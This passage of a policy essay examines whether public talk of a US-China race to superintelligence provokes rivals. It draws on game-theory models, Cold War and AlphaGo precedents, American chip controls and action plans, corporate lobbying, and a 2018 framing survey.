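- **The extremist must know something about his own leader.** His statement works because it reveals that the leader is wavering. An extremist who has to guess may provoke B while A stays dovish, which is the result he least wants.
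- **The leaders must be unsure of each other.** Some possible leaders must be committed hawks and some committed doves, with a wide spread in between.
- **People must pay attention.** The model also has an outcome in which everyone ignores the extremist and his statements change nothing. That outcome disappears if B's leader gains enough at home from reacting toughly, under some further technical conditions.

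The 2024 essayists match the extremist fairly well in their aims, since they wanted a strong American effort and no Chinese one, but less well in their knowledge. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, so he could tell a Chinese reader a good deal about the American laboratories but little about what a president would decide. His appeal could even mildly reassure that reader. Baliga and Sjöström apply the same logic to attacks on India by militants whom Pakistan's intelligence agency sponsored. They call the attacks moderately good news, because the agency would have had less reason to provoke India if Pakistan's leaders had already been implacable. A Chinese analyst could likewise infer that Aschenbrenner was calling for a government project because Washington did not have one. A hawkish speech by a senior official would be much more alarming.

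Talk can also calm a conflict. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, the two leaders can exchange messages of their own before they act. If committed hawks are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which these messages make peace almost certain, even when everyone would race without them. Fairly tough leaders identify themselves by sending a hawkish message, so more peaceable leaders no longer have to fear that a dovish message comes from a fairly tough one. Baliga and Sjöström do not know how far such messages could offset an extremist's influence. But the possibility suggests that the effect of an essay depends partly on what the two governments are telling each other at the time.

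### Talk that changes what governments want

In these games, the scores stay fixed while beliefs about the rival change. Critics of *Situational Awareness* who draw on securitisation theory think that public argument also changes the scores. In their account, an issue becomes a security matter only when a speaker with authority presents it as one and an audience agrees. The number of deaths the issue causes does not determine whether this happens. Road accidents kill far more Americans than terrorism does, but of the two, only terrorism has led the United States to invade another country.

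These critics rely on the political scientist Nathan Sears, whose 2023 dissertation examined how great powers dealt with dangers to all of humanity, from nuclear weapons to the hole in the ozone layer. Sears argued that they failed to cooperate when each came to see the issue mainly as a matter of national survival. The critics think Aschenbrenner is helping to create the dangerous world he claims to describe, because he encourages this way of thinking. He presents China as the main threat and superintelligence as the means of defeating it, when he could have presented superintelligence itself as a threat to both countries.

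They give two reasons why the difference matters in practice. First, a government is unlikely to spend the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner's project would need unless it believes its survival is at stake. Without that alarm, superintelligence might be considerably further off, and agreeing to delay it might seem a small sacrifice. Second, Aschenbrenner wants to use the lead for safety work, but officials who had come to see AI as a struggle for survival would find it very hard to stop for six months while ahead.

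The second reason seems to me the more damaging, because it applies even if the United States wins the lead that Aschenbrenner wants.

The theory can explain how people come to treat something as a threat, but it cannot show that the threat is imaginary. The critics also want governments to accept that something threatens survival, in their case AI itself. And an essayist's words do not securitise an issue until officials act on them.

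Katzke and Futerman raise a different difficulty for Sears, which is that a government may fully recognise a danger to humanity and still put the nation first. In their example, American leaders are about to build superintelligence and think there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. They also think there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they stop, and that Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction. They go ahead because 10 percent is less than 20. If they had put the chance of a Chinese programme at 5 percent, they would have stopped for the same reason. A race narrative that raises this estimate can therefore lead a government to risk everyone's survival.

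### Why winning might not be worth it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that believers in a race have misjudged the payoff for racing alone. Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, they think a rival would have good reason to attack an American superintelligence project before it was finished. They add that the rival might attack hoping the war would stay limited.

They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no Chinese programme to race against. The project might stay secret, but its construction sites and electricity use would probably give it away. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying adds to the problem, because the American lead disappears if Chinese spies succeed, and China has more reason to attack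 if they fail.

Katzke and Futerman argue that people are more likely to lose control of a superintelligence if it gives a state a decisive advantage, because a state could pull so far ahead only if its AI improved extremely fast, leaving very little time to develop methods of control. They do not estimate how likely this loss of control is. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a handful of Americans overwhelming power over their own country, which would endanger the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

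If leaders accept all this, they value mutual restraint more than winning alone, and they face a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with scores of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table swaps the two middle cases, apparently by mistake.) With these scores, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other side also holds back is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so even quite unreliable inspections would be enough.

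That low threshold depends on treating defeat as only slightly worse than a joint race. Elsewhere, the paper assumes that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If holding back alone scores −10, the threshold rises to 11/19, or about 58 percent. Cooperation is still possible, but it needs much more trust, and race talk can do much more harm.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to preventive war. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over "ostensibly harmless activity". But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

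They add that developers will disagree about how to avoid losing control of AI, and that the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. A race could therefore harm a country even if its own laboratories were careful. For this reason, they want states to share what they learn about controlling AI, as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

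Rendall and colleagues suggest that the narrative itself could compel China to race, but they do not explain how. The trust dilemma could explain it, but only if Chinese leaders treat American talk as evidence of what the United States will do. Rendall and colleagues also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which does not look like what a government determined to win above all else would do. Leaders in Beijing who give more weight to chip shipments than to essays might remain fairly confident of American restraint.

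### Which game the two countries are in

Defenders of the warnings can reply that the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If the winner gains lasting dominance, winning alone may be worth more than any agreement, and a government might cheat even if it fully trusted its rival. Katzke and Futerman's answer can persuade only leaders who take the risks of war and loss of control seriously. A leader who expects lasting dominance but doesn't believe in those risks would still assign winning alone a payoff of 5.

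Defenders can also say that silence would leave the United States unprepared, even though its laboratories understand the technology best. The original scores show roughly when they would be right. Suppose a warning makes both countries race, while silence leaves the United States holding back. The warning is then worth 2 to the United States whatever China had planned. Silence is worth 4 if China would have held back and 0 if China was going to race anyway, so it is better only if the chance that China was going to race is below one half. If being left behind is worth −4 to Americans too, rather than 0, that chance must be below one quarter.

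This calculation assumes that a warning always provokes China, which is unfair to the people giving the warnings. It is also unfair to their critics, because it ignores quieter kinds of preparation, such as better security at the laboratories.

Which game applies depends partly on technical facts. One is whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. If he is right, winning the race alone is worth much less. A second is how likely developers are to lose control. A third is whether each side could tell that the other was holding back. Katzke and Futerman think each side could, because the largest data centres are easy to see, but concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

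Chinese leaders in a trust dilemma would want an agreement they could verify, and would keep it as long as the Americans did, while leaders in a prisoner's dilemma might sign the same agreement and look for ways around it. In a trust dilemma, Chinese efforts should also grow after alarming American moves and ease after reassuring ones. In a prisoner's dilemma, they should continue regardless of what the United States does. If the deterrence model is right, they should grow when the United States seems to be slackening. A large Chinese programme would fit all three models, so its existence alone would not show which is right.

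## Earlier cases of claims that moved a rival

Governments have often had to judge a rival's technology from speeches, rumours and spies' reports. In some cases, enough information has since become public to compare what a government heard with what it then did. Few of these cases involve a public argument like the one in the 2024 essays, and the evidence about motives is often poor.

### Star Wars and the 863 Program

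In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon got the nickname Star Wars because some of the proposed defences would operate in space. Reagan had Soviet missiles in mind, but Chinese scientists were paying attention too. China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* describes a meeting that discussed both Star Wars and the future of China's space industry. Ren Xinmin, a leading space scientist, argued there that China would fall further behind the other space powers without its own astronauts and space station.

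On 3 March 1986, four senior scientists wrote to China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, proposing that China keep up with the world's strategic high technologies. Wang Daheng, an optics specialist, had drafted the letter and revised it for more than a month. The magazine article *863计划* (刘, 2019) gives the background as Star Wars, the European research programme Eureka, and a ten-year Japanese science policy. Deng replied two days later that the matter needed a quick decision. More than 200 experts then worked on the proposal for half a year, according to the Shanghai news service Kankanews, and the leadership issued the plan in November. It became known as the 863 Program, after the year and month of the letter.

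The link to Star Wars is fairly direct, since Chinese accounts of the programme's origin mention it. But they also mention Europe and Japan, and China's Ministry of Science and Technology, in *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, gives a broader reason, a worldwide "new technology revolution and competition". Deng had called science and technology a productive force as early as 1978. China would probably have started a similar programme without Reagan's speech, though perhaps later or with less money for space and lasers. The magazine article also appeared 33 years after the plan, when the Chinese press was celebrating the plan's success and had reason to favour a story of far-sighted scientists and a decisive leader.

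The Chinese scientists were worried about the technologies that American laboratories would develop while trying to build Reagan's missile shield, so it hardly mattered to them that the shield was never built. China's response, the 863 Program, was much broader than missile defence. It covered biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials, and aimed to narrow the gap with the leading countries. This was ordinary competition, even though an American military programme helped to prompt it.

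### A deception about germ weapons

In 1959, the FBI arranged for a US Army sergeant named Cassidy to catch the attention of a Soviet naval attaché and pose as a traitor. For about two decades, Cassidy passed secrets to the Soviet Union, some of them false. Ramsay, in *Cold War Stories*, recounts that the false ones exaggerated America's chemical weapons programme to lead Soviet chemists into a dead end. The historian Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, told a conference at Princeton that the operation may instead have spurred the Soviets to produce deadlier chemical and biological agents.

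Garthoff's *Polyakov's Run* (2000) describes a related deception. Through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, and others, Moscow received false reports that the United States still had a biological weapons programme after President Nixon had ended it in November 1969. If Soviet leaders believed these reports and expanded their own programme to keep up, this would be an unusually pure example of a false claim changing a rival's behaviour.

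CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, dates the deception from about 1965 to the middle of 1971. The timing fits, since the Soviet Central Committee approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, call the deception "a horrendous mistake". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports another claim from their book, that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same.

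However, nobody has found any mention of the deception in the Soviet record. CISSM notes that none of the available Politburo documents mention it and that no informant had heard of it. It also does not appear in any known version of the 1971 memorandum in which Soviet scientists proposed the expansion. This absence is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, the official documents of the time are still secret, and the scientists who later talked had not been senior enough to know how the leadership decided.

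The expansion may have had other causes. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and Zilinskas thinks biologists "played the military card" to get genetic engineering into the country's laboratories. The leadership may also have seen a chance to get ahead because the Americans had given up their weapons. This last explanation conflicts with Garthoff's, because it requires the Soviets to have believed Nixon rather than Polyakov.

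Officials of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the programme that the Americans were doing the same work, but never showed them any evidence. Like the white Americans in Biggs's discussion of segregated schools, the officials may have been justifying something they wanted to do anyway. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s, so at most the deception enlarged an existing programme.

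### The German bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable when it began. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leó Szilárd had helped write. It warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The German army started a uranium project that autumn.

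By the middle of 1942, the German authorities had concluded that a bomb would take years and come too late to affect the war. They kept a modest research effort going and put their scarce labour and materials into other weapons. At the time, the Americans were expanding their work into the Manhattan Project, which in its most expensive year cost about 0.4 percent of national output. The Americans had no way of knowing that they were no longer in a race. It was late 1944 before an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved.

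The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around that time because its original purpose was gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, argues that once it became obvious there was no rival, the project's leaders should have asked what they would do after winning, since an American bomb was bound to make the Soviet Union want one. But the United States was still fighting Japan, and by then its leaders had begun to think about their position after the war.

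The Manhattan Project was secret, so it can't show that American talk provokes a rival. Germany never responded to the project, but the Soviet Union did, partly because of the secrecy. In 1942, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He guessed that the scientists who had written them were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project. Soviet spies had already reported on British research. Stalin approved a small programme, and turned it into a crash programme only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945.

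This history partly supports the defenders of the 2024 essays. Keeping quiet did not stop the Soviets from finding out, and the bomb itself influenced Stalin more than any warning about it. But Flyorov could draw his conclusion from physicists' silence only because they had published freely before.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in October. In November, a committee set up by President Eisenhower warned him in the secret Gaither Report that the Soviets might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. By the following summer, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and the Air Force feared there would eventually be thousands. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged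 these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

Satellite photographs eventually showed that the claim about the factories was false. In September 1961, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The Soviets had about four missiles ready to fire from Plesetsk, in northern Russia, while the United States had roughly forty. The Soviets had decided to wait for better missiles because their first was enormous and took a long time to fuel.

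Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, later wrote that this discovery changed his view of Soviet intentions as well as Soviet strength. If Khrushchev had wanted to blackmail or disarm the United States, the years around 1960 were his only chance, and he had not taken it. RAND analysts had assumed that a hostile government able to build the missiles would build them.

The missile gap reverses the usual worry about AI, because an autocracy's claims provoked a democracy. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength, Americans with their own reasons for alarm believed him, and the United States built far more missiles than the Soviets had. His claim of superiority was close to what Merton called a suicidal prophecy, since it helped to keep the Soviets from gaining that superiority.

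It is harder to show that the American build-up then drove the Soviets to race. On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States was well ahead. Nine days later the Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear bomb in history, but this was not a response to Gilpatric, since Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October. Many historians think the American lead was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, and the Soviets built long-range missiles in large numbers later in the decade. By then, however, they also had other reasons to build, because better missiles were available and they wanted to avenge their humiliation in the Cuban crisis.

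He and Heeks quote a comparison of current fears about Chinese technology with the missile gap and an earlier "bomber gap", both of which turned out to be fictional. Such mistakes continued even with satellites. Ramsay describes a 1989 CIA review that found that every major estimate from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overstated Soviet plans to modernise and expand the nuclear arsenal. One reason was that analysts expected the rapid build-up of the late 1960s to be repeated, but the Soviets never came near that rate again. Analysts of AI could make the same mistake if they treat one burst of Chinese spending as a permanent trend.

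### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go. The game originated in China more than two thousand years ago, and by one widely repeated estimate, 280 million people there watched the match. In May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, a stronger version of the program beat Ke Jie, a Chinese teenager then ranked first in the world. The authorities stopped Chinese outlets from showing the games live. Two months later, China's State Council released its New Generation AI Development Plan.

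Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, popularised the idea that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment". AlphaGo's match in Wuzhen in May 2017 came too late to have prompted China's AI plan, which the science ministry was already drafting by March. Its 2016 match against Lee Sedol is a more plausible trigger. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times in July 2017 that the match had made a deep impression on the country's politicians. But the State Council had already included AI among the eleven priorities of Internet Plus, a plan for spreading online technology through the economy, in July 2015. AlphaGo seems to have made AI a higher priority for Chinese officials who already wanted to develop it.

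The American government then gave China a model. In October 2016, the White House published a general report on AI and a research strategy, followed in December by a report on automation and jobs. They were mostly about funding, safety, education and employment, with little about beating China. But the research strategy included a chart showing that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo. The State Council's plan covered many of the same topics as the American reports. China was partly responding to this American effort, though the Trump administration, which took office in January 2017, at first did little with the reports.

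American military planning was a more threatening signal. In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for new technologies, including robotics and autonomous systems, that would preserve America's military lead. The effort became known as the Third Offset, after two Cold War efforts to make up for larger Soviet forces, first with nuclear weapons and then with precision-guided ones. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, put AI at its centre and named China and Russia as the rivals it was meant to deter. Chinese military writers followed the Third Offset closely, and some saw AlphaGo as a hint of how machines might one day outthink human commanders. It is uncertain how much these writers influenced the State Council's civilian plan. The plan included a section on sharing AI between civilian and military users, but most of its targets were for research and industry.

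The plan contains the best evidence that foreign activity mattered. Near the start, the State Council calls AI a new focus of international competition and says the leading developed countries are treating it as a way to strengthen their economies and protect their security. Officials who want money have good reason to mention foreign rivals, as did the scientists of 1986. Still, AlphaGo, three White House reports and a Pentagon strategy aimed partly at China probably made some difference.

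American readers then made the plan sound more ambitious than it was. The State Council wanted China to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and reach a world-leading level by 2030. In November 2017, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and chair of a Pentagon advisory board, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and "dominate" the AI industries by 2030. Schmidt took the dates from the plan, but "dominate" was his interpretation. For 2030, the State Council used the phrase 世界主要人工智能创新中心, which can mean "a major world centre for AI innovation" or "the world's primary centre for AI innovation", because Chinese has no articles and 主要 covers both "major" and "primary". A widely used English translation uses the second reading.

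The plan appeared as Washington was becoming more hostile to China in general. The National Security Strategy of 2017 named China a "strategic competitor". He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in Wired, which reported that American media had been full of talk about an AI arms race by that summer. The plan cannot have caused all of this, but it gave people who were already worried about China an official document with dates in it, and American lobbyists later made good use of it.

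This exchange is the closest precedent for the loop that critics of the 2024 essays fear, because each government reacted to the other and each reaction seemed to justify the next. But the Americans who influenced the plan had not claimed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the rest, and China responded with targets for research, industry and education rather than a race for decisive advantage. The idea of a bid for dominance came from how Americans interpreted those targets.

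The Chinese government also reacted quickly. The 863 Program appeared eight months after the scientists' letter, and the 2017 plan appeared sixteen months after the Lee Sedol match. These cases suggest that a Chinese response to an alarming American signal need not take many years to appear. But two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the government published both plans, whereas it might keep a military programme for superintelligence secret.

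### Claims that left the rival unmoved

The Soviet response to Reagan's Star Wars programme shows that a government can take a rival's claim seriously and still decide not to imitate it. The programme worried the Soviet Union, its intended target, much more than it worried China. Mikhail Gorbachev turned down a sweeping arms agreement at Reykjavik in 1986 because Reagan would not confine the programme to the laboratory. The Soviets funded their own research, some of it begun before Reagan announced his programme, but they did not race to build a comparable shield. Many of their experts concluded that defeating the American shield with decoys and extra warheads would be far cheaper than building one.

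During the missile gap, Americans spent years saying in public that the Soviets were building hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Soviet leaders certainly heard these claims, but the claims did not make them race, and they kept waiting for a better missile.

Reassurance can fail too. Nixon publicly announced the end of the American biological weapons programme, and the United States destroyed its stocks and invited senior Soviet officials to see for themselves. CISSM describes their reaction as dismissive and disdainful. If the Soviets did believe Polyakov, they trusted false secret information over a true public statement. This casts doubt on the hope, based on Jervis's spiral model, that friendlier American language would calm Beijing.

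When a government hears an alarming claim and carries on as before, there is little to write about, so such cases attract less attention than the Manhattan Project. Suppose a hundred alarming claims reach rival governments and five prompt a new programme. A writer who starts from the programmes and looks for an earlier alarm will find those five cases, which all seem to show that alarms cause races, and miss the other ninety-five. Historical examples can therefore show that a claim is able to move a rival, but not how often this happens or how likely it is with AI.

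A collection of phantom races also leaves out the times when governments worried too little. After Hiroshima, many American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade or more to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Someone who had studied only the missile gap would conclude that American estimates of an enemy are always too high, while someone who had studied only the Soviet bomb would conclude that they are always too low and would have been badly misled about Soviet missiles in 1958.

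## How the race claim shaped American policy

Hanania fears that China will copy whatever priority Washington gives to AI, so *Situational Awareness* could set off a Chinese effort even if Xi Jinping never reads it. He points out that China has long borrowed ideas from the West, including communism, expert advice that influenced its market reforms, and the alarm about population growth that inspired the one-child policy. He assumes that Chinese government offices commission reports on AI and security, as they do on most subjects, but doubts that the leadership would make AI a top priority without a cue from Washington.

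Hanania is describing imitation, which could happen even if American policy did China no harm. In a security dilemma, by contrast, China would respond because the policy threatened it. Since imitators copy what they see, what American officials did matters as much as what they said. If Washington spent heavily on a superintelligence project, China might do the same, whereas copying a policy of mostly helping companies sell chips and software abroad would lead to ordinary competition. Hanania doubts that American officials could pursue a single goal for long, because the American system has many veto points and usually leaves new technology to private companies.

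### The chip controls came first

The most important American measure against Chinese AI, the export controls of October 2022, came twenty months before Aschenbrenner's essays. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces them to earlier restrictions on particular Chinese firms. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Commerce Department justified the 2022 rules by citing the use of advanced chips in weapons, military planning and human rights abuses, rather than a race to AGI.

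Transformer argues that worry about AGI was nevertheless part of the motive. It cites a Wired report linking the controls to a small group of officials and researchers, including Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. But in Transformer's own chronology, senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it did a month after the controls took effect. That concern better explains why the Biden administration kept tightening the controls than why it introduced them. By January 2025, Axios journalists were reporting that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

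Congress had also absorbed the idea before 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings, which began in May 2023, and identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the premises senators and witnesses shared. China appeared in the hearings as a bad example as well as a rival. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against adopting regulations like China's.

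Aschenbrenner and Amodei were therefore writing for policymakers in Washington who already believed in some kind of race. Their writing may still have changed policymakers' idea of that race by adding superintelligence and the survival of democracy to it.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for something close to what Aschenbrenner had predicted. Its first recommendation was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members voted for the report, though they were voting on 32 recommendations at once.

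The two main tools the commissioners proposed were long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a "DX rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for obtaining supplies. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, explained in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the rating would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sold, without allowing it to seize private property.

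The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the proposal the day it appeared, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong 2024). Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found AGI mentioned only in the recommendation that the United States race to build it. He also found basic errors, such as references to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3". Ball noticed the same gap between the recommendation and the rest of the report, and suspected that some of its authors had inserted the idea to test public reaction.

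The Decoder quotes the report's judgement that the United States and China are "neck and neck" across critical technologies, with the United States ahead in AI models. This is evidence of ordinary competition, but it doesn't support Helberg's claim.

Lovely's evidence about China is weaker than his criticism of the report. He relies heavily on the State Council's 2017 plan, which reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and the technical errors have no bearing on Chinese intentions. He does not claim to know that China isn't racing. His best point is that a well-resourced commission asked for a wartime effort without giving a reason to think China had begun one. The reason might be secret, since the commissioners received classified briefings and could put sensitive findings in a classified annex. But the examples they gave of briefing topics do not include AI.

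Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China is, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to tell them. Three months later, The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying of the Chinese, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." No observation could count against this assumption, although governments do sometimes learn too late what a rival can do, as Americans did with the first Soviet atomic bomb. A weak Chinese model would fit the assumption, since the best would be hidden, and so would a strong one. When DeepSeek released R1, Kuiken's colleague Randall Schriver called the timing "really quite helpful" because the new administration was considering tighter export controls.

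The essays plausibly influenced the commission, but the main evidence is the timing. The recommendation does not credit anyone with the idea, and people in the industry had been using the phrase "AGI Manhattan Project" for years. Even if no project followed, a foreign government could read the proposal as an official American body asking for a race.

### What the White House adopted

The Trump administration adopted the language of the race but used it for a different policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens with the claim that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the next sentence, which Arbel and Tokson also quote, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and enjoy broad economic and military benefits. That prize is large but much smaller than the permanent power over a rival that Aschenbrenner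 described. Ball, who had criticised the commission's proposal, worked in the White House that year and helped to draft the plan.

Vice President JD Vance worried that if Americans paused for safety's sake, they might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the military to adopt AI widely and argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Critics of race talk fear this kind of reasoning, which here accompanied an order to the armed forces.

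Other officials rejected the premise behind an AGI race. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". A government that believed him would have little reason to rush to build AGI.

Four months after the Action Plan, Trump wrote in an executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), that America was in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a research platform, which is not the programme the commission wanted. The goal, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), is to double the productivity and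 impact of American research.

The administration was also inconsistent in comparing the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), the press release for the order, names the Apollo moon programme as the inspiration. Gizmodo reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, called the mission the largest gathering of federal scientific resources since Apollo. Apollo was also a race against a communist rival, but its purpose was prestige and exploration, not a weapon. The Manhattan Project had a single objective and a very large budget, whereas Scientific American points out that the order set no budget for Genesis and followed huge cuts to federal research funding.

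A Chinese planner who saw only a headline about a new Manhattan Project might imagine much more than the science programme the order describes.

### How companies used the claim

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, is the fullest account of where the race language came from. It traces how the technology industry used the race claim to promote its policies, comparing material including advertisements, lobbying documents and testimony to Congress with the contracts and policies that companies wanted. It finds that firms invoked China to ask for lighter regulation, military business and, in some cases, export controls. One of the four also summarised much of the work in Transformer.

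By their account, the practice began soon after China published its 2017 plan. Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

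According to a New Yorker article that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", which shows that such claims do not always persuade. If the account is accurate, Altman was describing a Chinese crash programme to the American government seven years before Aschenbrenner predicted one.

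OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the submission's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", which is also the target year in China's 2017 plan. Anthropic's submission also referred to Chinese progress on powerful AI, while Google wrote more neutrally of a "global AI competition".

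The authors have their own connections to this debate. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article discloses this and names Open Philanthropy among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about AGI.

### What lobbying can and cannot explain

When a company cites China in asking for a policy and later gets it, officials may have wanted the policy already. Pentagon spending on AI, for example, might have risen after 2021 because the technology was improving quickly and the war in Ukraine had shown how useful drones were. Companies also tailor their arguments to whoever is in office, so a resemblance between OpenAI's submission and the Action Plan could mean that OpenAI had adopted the administration's language.

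People who invoked the race with China won one fight over AI regulation and lost another, so the argument's influence is hard to judge from either case alone. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out large models without considering how risky their uses were. In 2025, lobbyists used the China argument to push for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

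The race claim also cannot determine a policy on its own, because people use it to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China so that democracies stay ahead. Nvidia wants to sell China those chips, and argues that America wins by spreading its technology around the world. Since both companies accept that there is a race, an administration's choice between their positions must depend on something else, such as its view of how near AGI is or which executives it trusts.

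The race claim seems to affect how people justify policies more than which policies they choose. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, finds the claim in arguments against antitrust rules and privacy laws, and in arguments for subsidies. Calling something a matter of competition with China can make it harder to oppose, but the effect may weaken with repeated use. In 2026, supporters of the industry invoked China against opponents of new data centres. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks as saying that "when everything becomes a China national security issue, nothing becomes" one.

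### Testing the frame on the public

An experiment can separate the effect of an argument from the views people already hold. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes one such experiment, part of a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. The participants first read that analysts thought an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then read a nationalist argument for staying ahead, another read about the risks of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read nothing more.

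Zhang and Dafoe then asked about two policies. One was to invest more in military AI so America wouldn't fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard with China to avoid the dangers of such a race, even if America gave up some of its advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and the messages did little to change their answers.

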